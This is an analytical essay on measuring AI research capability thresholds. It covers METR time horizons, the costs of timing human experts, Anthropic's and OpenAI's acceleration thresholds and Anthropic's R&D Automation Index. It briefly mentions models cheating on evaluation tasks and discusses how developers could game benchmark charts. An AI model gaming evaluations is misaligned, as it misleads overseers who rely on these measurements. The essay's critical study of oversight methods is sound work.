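The effect of leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of research engineering problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. METR suspects that the model is just very good at making programs run better. Even without memorisation, strength in one kind of work could add several hours to a model's measured task length.

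All the results in the table are within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest is barely inside it. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. A policy could fix the method in advance to stop a company from picking the most convenient result, but it would then need a procedure for correcting mistakes like the one METR found.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether task length is an even scale of difficulty for AI. He reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Lee, leading models' time horizons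 rose from 4 minutes to 40 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so some of the apparent growth in that period may come from the uneven scale.

### The cost of timing experts

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks and pay people to do them. The table assumes that an evaluator wants three successful timings per task and pays $100 an hour. It assumes that half of human attempts at an 8-hour task succeed, which is about the success rate for the longer tasks in METR's original study. The rate is probably lower for even longer tasks, since people have more time to get stuck or take another job, so the table assumes a third for 40-hour tasks and a fifth for 350-hour tasks. It also assumes that the evaluator still pays people who fail or give up, and that they stop halfway through on average.

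Each successful timing requires T × (1 + ½ × (1 − s)/s) paid hours, where T is the length of the task in hours and s is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Task length | Paid hours if every attempt succeeds | Paid hours with failures | Cost of one task | Cost of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 24 | 36 | $3,600 | $108,000 |
| 40 hours | 120 | 240 | $24,000 | $720,000 |
| 350 hours | 1,050 | 3,150 | $315,000 | $9.5 million |

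Baselining a single 350-hour task would take more paid time than the 2,529 hours spent on all the baselines in the original study by Kwa and colleagues. The success rates for the longer tasks are guesses, but even if nobody gave up, thirty tasks would take 31,500 hours, or almost 16 years of work for one person. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it would be a major expense for a nonprofit. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's authors explained that the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

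Three timings give only a rough estimate of a task's length. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length. Under the same statistical model, averaging three timings narrows this to a factor of about 1.8, so a task listed at 350 hours could plausibly take from 200 to 620. To get within 25%, an evaluator would need about 20 successful timings, or 7,000 paid hours for this one task, plus the hours spent on failed attempts.

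Measured task lengths also come out too short when the slowest people don't finish. If five experts would need 200, 280, 350, 440 and 610 hours, and their contract ends after 400, only the three fastest finish. The geometric mean of their times is 270 hours, compared with 350 for all five. METR expects the opposite error in its existing task set, because the tasks that look longest in noisy data are often those whose length it has overestimated. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel.

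An evaluator only has to time people on a task once and can then use it on every new model. But the tasks may not stay useful for long. If models' horizon doubled every 89 days, it would grow from 40 hours to 350 in about nine months. A 350-hour task takes an expert almost nine weeks of full-time work, however many experts the evaluator hires.

### Cheaper substitutes

METR relied on estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set. It found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which is close to the threefold error of a single timing. Estimating can be a sensible choice because it takes an expert a few minutes, instead of the two months needed to do the task.

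The fourfold figure probably makes estimates of very long tasks look more accurate than they are, because METR could check an estimate only if somebody later finished the task. Errors in the same direction also don't average out. If METR's staff thought that all month-long tasks took twice as long as they really do, adding fifty more of them would not help. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the guessed lengths of long tasks as one reason she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

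Records of past projects can provide tasks that took several months, without paying anyone to repeat them. A company might know that two engineers rebuilt its data system between March and June, but not how many hours they spent on it. The engineers also already understood the old system, so an outsider would have taken longer. If the finished code is online, it may also be in a model's training data.

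The monthly success rates OpenAI publishes reflect the messiness of real work, but they depend on estimated task lengths and on what researchers choose to delegate, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used these data and similar figures from Google to estimate 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam compared those figures with horizons that people had extrapolated from a general capability score, and found the extrapolated ones 33 and 41 times as long. The extrapolation uses the rule that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results on many benchmarks. The rule gives estimates for models that METR has not tested, without running any tasks, but it assumes that a relationship seen in the past holds at lengths where nobody has checked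 it. If the true figure is six points per doubling, a 15-point rise means a horizon 5.7 times as long instead of 8 times, and the error grows with every new model. The gap Naam found doesn't show how well the rule predicts METR's own results, since research assignments also differ from METR's tasks.

A developer that only wants to rule out a long horizon needs much less evidence. If a model could do month-long tasks half the time, it would fail five unrelated ones in a row only about 3% of the time, so five failures are good evidence that its 50% horizon is below a month. The tasks don't need exact timings as long as each clearly takes at least a month. Ruling out a 10% success rate would take 29 failures. METR's two 20-hour projects for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were a small test of this kind. Like the 2-8 hour checkpoint, such a test stops being useful once models start to succeed.

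### Hours and jobs compared

| Criterion | Duration threshold | Role threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for tasks of up to a working day, very high for tasks of two months | Low for a staff survey, high for a month-long trial against new employees |
| Repeatability | Good if the tasks, scoring rules and analysis stay the same | Poor, since answers depend on the wording and on who gives them |
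| Room above current models | Very little in the tasks METR used until autumn 2026 | Plenty in the definition, but little in the short tests used to assess it |
| Outside verification | Possible for any public model, harder before release | Possible only with access to a company's staff and their work |
| Resistance to gaming | Moderate, because most tasks are secret but few are long | Weak, because the company usually asks the questions and judges the answers |
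| Closeness to the feared outcome | Distant, since the tasks are mostly tidy software problems | Close, since the job includes judgement and teamwork |

Repeating a task-length measurement takes more work than the table suggests. METR runs a model six times on each task, uses software and people to flag possible cheating, and has several reviewers check the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model, and in the months after May 2026 its chart had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A company's own staff can answer a survey in days, but their answers about the next model will be hard to compare with the earlier ones because their habits and expectations will have changed.

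Measurements in hours can be gamed too. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range leading models were in during 2025, and that the topic of each task was public. A company could train its model on those topics, perhaps without intending to influence the chart. Three extra passes out of 14 would raise the success rate in that range by 21 percentage points. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which prevents a model from learning the answers but not from practising similar problems. Developers can influence a role assessment more easily, by rewording a survey question or choosing which employees to ask.

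For tasks of up to about a working day, a threshold based on task length was clearly easier to measure than one based on replacing a human role. METR could pay several people to do such tasks, score most of the tasks automatically, and find many that models still failed. No company has done anything comparable for a researcher's job.

That advantage shrinks as tasks approach the length of a research project. The evaluator has fewer tasks, is less certain how long they take people, and usually can't grade the results automatically. To measure success on two-month projects, it would have to hire skilled people for two months, give them and the model the same loosely defined assignment, and ask senior researchers to grade the results. This is nearly the same as a trial that compares a model with new employees, and just as expensive. The evaluator might as well test whether the model can do the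 job, since the trial would also show how it takes instructions and works with colleagues.

A cheap test made of tasks that take a person an afternoon is still useful for models that fail it, including the smaller models that companies release alongside their best ones. For the strongest models of late 2026, applying a threshold in hours requires either the new long tasks or a lot of extrapolation.

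### A rough public number or a private judgement

Supporters of time horizons can accept nearly all these criticisms and still prefer time horizons to the other methods companies use. Because METR's code and data are public, other people can find mistakes. Fithian tested whether human time was an even scale, and the forum author counted the tasks in each range. METR found the software error that had inflated its results, and readers could see how much each model's horizon changed. By contrast, when Anthropic asked 16 employees about Opus 4.6, only METR and a few others could see more than the summary.

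Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report because it considered that evidence proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's admission that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The researchers may well be right, but without that evidence a sceptic can't check their reasoning as Fithian could check the horizons.

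Public estimates of task length also let forecasters discover that they were wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and by 5 March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The estimate was very noisy, but it was definite enough to change her mind. A prediction that AI would "nearly" replace a junior researcher by December would have been much harder to refute.

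The defence is weaker when people infer more from the number than it supports. One of the METR method's main authors still stands by its core results, but according to METR's January 2026 note, he complains that many people overstate its precision. A board that sees only "11.3 hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol might think the model is safely below a 20-hour limit, although another scoring rule puts it above 270 hours. The public figure also doesn't guarantee an independent assessment, since METR's conclusion about that model relied partly on OpenAI's own scores and OpenAI again had to approve the report.

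A policy could guard against false precision by applying its limit to the upper end of a model's confidence interval. Under a 20-hour limit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pass because its interval ends below six hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol would not pass, even with cheating counted as failure, because their intervals extend to 55 and 40 hours. Their developers would have to take precautions or pay for enough long tasks to narrow the interval, so the companies would bear the consequences of poor measurement instead of the public.

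## Thresholds stated as a faster pace of AI progress

An acceleration threshold specifies a speed-up in AI progress, which role and duration thresholds for AI research are meant to predict. A model can meet it even if it lacks an essential skill, and any speed-up from running a thousand fast copies counts toward it. But the developer has to measure the pace of progress and estimate what it would have been without AI.

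### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's 2025 AI R&D-5 threshold required the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

In February 2026 the company replaced this with a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that the phrase could mean doubling either the progress of AI's overall capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 of the policy adopted the first meaning.

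It also changed the comparison, so that the pace now had to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Automation had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power. Anthropic's example was a normal year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Double that pace would be an 81-fold gain in a year. By the older yardstick of 35-fold a year, 81-fold growth is about 1.24 years of progress, well short of AI R&D-5. The 9-fold year is an illustration, but it shows that the choice of baseline can matter as much as the factor of two.

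In July Anthropic made the test stricter. The pace must now also be double the fastest the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. If slower growth in computing would have halved the pace of progress, but AI doubled it back to its old rate, Anthropic would not count this, because the slowdown could keep cancelling the gains from AI. Excluding this case is reasonable if the concern is time for oversight, since new models would arrive no faster than before, but AI would be responsible for half the progress and people might understand much less of it. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

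OpenAI's acceleration threshold is one of its two signs of the Critical level, and the company calls it the lagging indicator. AI must bring about a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must last several months. If the baseline is Anthropic's 9-fold growth in a year, five times the pace would mean growth of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold, in a year.

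| Threshold | Required pace | Compared with | What has to grow faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | Double | Average of 2018 to 2024 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Double | 2018 to 2024 | "AI progress" |
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Double | Pace expected without significant AI help | Overall capabilities |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Double | That pace, and the fastest extended pace seen without such help | Overall capabilities |
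| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator (April 2025) | Five times | 2024 | Improvement from one model generation to the next |

### Why doubling productivity need not double progress

AI research needs computing power as well as labour. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. If AI doubles a company's effective labour while its computing power stays the same, the pace rises by only 41%. Doubling the pace would take four times the labour.

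Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined how other bottlenecks limit the gains from faster coding, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If a researcher spends half her time on code and half on work that AI can't help with, she can finish about 1.8 times as many projects when coding becomes ten times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the number. She may also have no more good ideas than before, in which case she will spend some of the extra capacity testing bad ones.

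METR's study inside Anthropic suggests a large gap between gains in productivity and gains in the pace of AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff with access to the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over the previous year, scores on a capability index had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. If both figures were right and described the same period, the increase in pace would be roughly the fourth root of the increase in productivity. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the best model was too new to have contributed to most of the measured progress. Still, a company that measured its pace of progress by employees' estimates of their own productivity would have reported a doubling long before it happened.

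### What became of the junior researcher

Anthropic left the entry-level researcher out of its table of thresholds in February 2026, two weeks after admitting that ruling out AI R&D-4 had become too subjective. In the new policy, it gave more general reasons for the change. It could not specify in detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough, so it proposed that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

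These reasons apply to any capability threshold. They explain why Anthropic wanted more room for judgement, but not why it preferred a threshold based on the pace of progress to one based on replacing a job, since deciding whether the pace has doubled also takes judgement.

A better explanation may be that the old threshold covered both sabotage and runaway progress. The February policy has a separate threshold for sabotage, so the research threshold could cover runaway progress alone. In April, Anthropic added the replacement of its entire research staff as a second way to meet the research threshold, so job replacement still plays a part.

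Meeting the threshold can still delay a model, but only sometimes. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets it, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delaying development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. Neither promise would apply in a close race with a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

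Anthropic finished some of the planned safeguards early. One was an internal method for finding ways around its misuse filters that works at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule and five weeks before the company declared the threshold met.

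### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most now.

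| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use alone |

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% must have been at AL3. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

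Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate them. If a newer Claude rated the same work higher than an older one did, the index would rise without any change in the work. Outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same records to measure this effect. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to publish similar figures using a common method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026).

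The index also doesn't measure pace. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. Supervision reduces that gain and Claude's help with the AL3 work adds to it, by an amount the index doesn't measure. The index is more useful for showing how quickly people are handing over work to Claude. The share Claude leads rose very quickly, from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

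### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's estimates of its own pace came close to the threshold during 2026 without clearly passing it. Its August risk report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had read the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. "Less than a factor of two" was therefore accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed a much smaller number.

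In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

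The estimate depends on models the public has never seen, so outsiders can't reproduce the trend, although they can test released models on METR's tasks. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate didn't change, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

A doubled pace might not meet Anthropic's definition either, because the definition compares progress with what it would have been without AI. METR's best guess, as Rodriguez reports it, is that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2. A pace of 2 is only 1.67 times that, and the threshold would require 2.4. At the top of METR's range, where the pace is 3, the same calculation gives 2.1 times the pace without AI, just over the threshold. At the bottom of the range it gives 1.2 times.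 These figures assume that AI contributed little to progress before October 2025. If it was already helping, the pace without AI would be lower, and so would the pace needed to meet the threshold.

This helps explain why well-informed people disagreed. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra read METR's later assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed it already.

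On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic added to its filing that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admitted it had not always recognised a significant acceleration at the time. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a further filing that it had determined it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

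| Date (2026) | Source | Estimated speed-up | Conclusion about the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 (1.97 by METR's calculation) | Not met |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | No sustained doubling |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) | Cotra thought it met |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | | Not met by this model, with uncertainty |
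| 10 November | Anthropic's filing | | Met, on expectation |

The last two rows are compatible, because the system card concerned one model and the filing concerned the company's research as a whole. But they show why acceleration thresholds are awkward to act on. A developer can put stronger safeguards on a model with a dangerous capability, but a faster pace of progress comes from many models, the people who use them and the chips they run on, so it is less obvious what to protect or which release to hold back. Anthropic's planned safeguards partly reflect this, because several of them, such as logging all critical development work, apply to the whole company rather than to one model.

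### The objection that the alarm comes too late

Critics of OpenAI's fivefold indicator object that the danger would already be present by the time the indicator is met. They estimate that about three years' worth of progress would happen first. If the "several months" for which the fivefold pace must last means six, that is 6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace, so three years is a slight overestimate. Six of those 30 months of progress would have happened without the speedup.

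However, the calculation leaves out the time needed to reach five times the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 5 over a year at a constant percentage rate, that year would bring another 30 months of progress. OpenAI would then have made five years of progress in 18 months before the indicator was fully met. A year at Anthropic's doubled pace brings two years of progress, but Anthropic's threshold can be met before the year ends because the company also counts a doubling that it expects.

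Requiring the pace to be sustained is especially awkward if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a generation takes 20 weeks, as OpenAI's example implies, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. The pace passes double after 59 weeks and five times after 83. If the pattern continued, all later generations, however many, would fit into the following 17 weeks. No real laboratory could do this, because training runs and experiments take time. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis of them. Even if the speedup were much milder, a company would still be waiting for confirmation during the months when it most needed to act.

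The critics also complain that nobody can check the indicator without a definition of "generational improvement". This is a serious gap, but setting the threshold at a large multiple partly makes up for it. METR's interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether progress had doubled but clearly excludes a fivefold pace. OpenAI could probably rule out its fivefold threshold with an equally rough measurement. The twofold threshold gives more warning, but its margin is about the size of the measurement error.

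OpenAI can also relax its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. A correct and timely finding that a system has reached the Critical level might therefore not lead to the halt that level is supposed to require.

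### Warnings before the limit

Supporters of acceleration thresholds can reply that the outcome only has to define the limit, while earlier signs provide the warning. OpenAI's framework already has this structure, with its leading indicator and its High level. The share of research that AI leads, the hours AI agents work and researchers' own estimates of their productivity can all change months before a finished model raises a benchmark score. None of these changes is dangerous in itself, so a company that treated one as a limit might stop unnecessarily, which it avoids by using them only as warnings.

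The reply holds only if a warning obliges the company to act. Anthropic's index has no threshold, and since February the company's policy has only suggested adding earlier thresholds. Informed observers can't be relied on to make up for the missing threshold either. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

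By allowing for expected progress, Anthropic could act before the benchmark scores were in. This is the best answer so far to the criticism that it acts too late, but it makes the company's judgment harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions, and that the filing leaves out which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when. Anthropic could publish a predicted range for its index score on a given date without revealing how it plans to get there. If its models then scored below that range, outsiders would know that the company had declared the threshold met too early, and if they scored well above it, that the company had again recognised the acceleration late.
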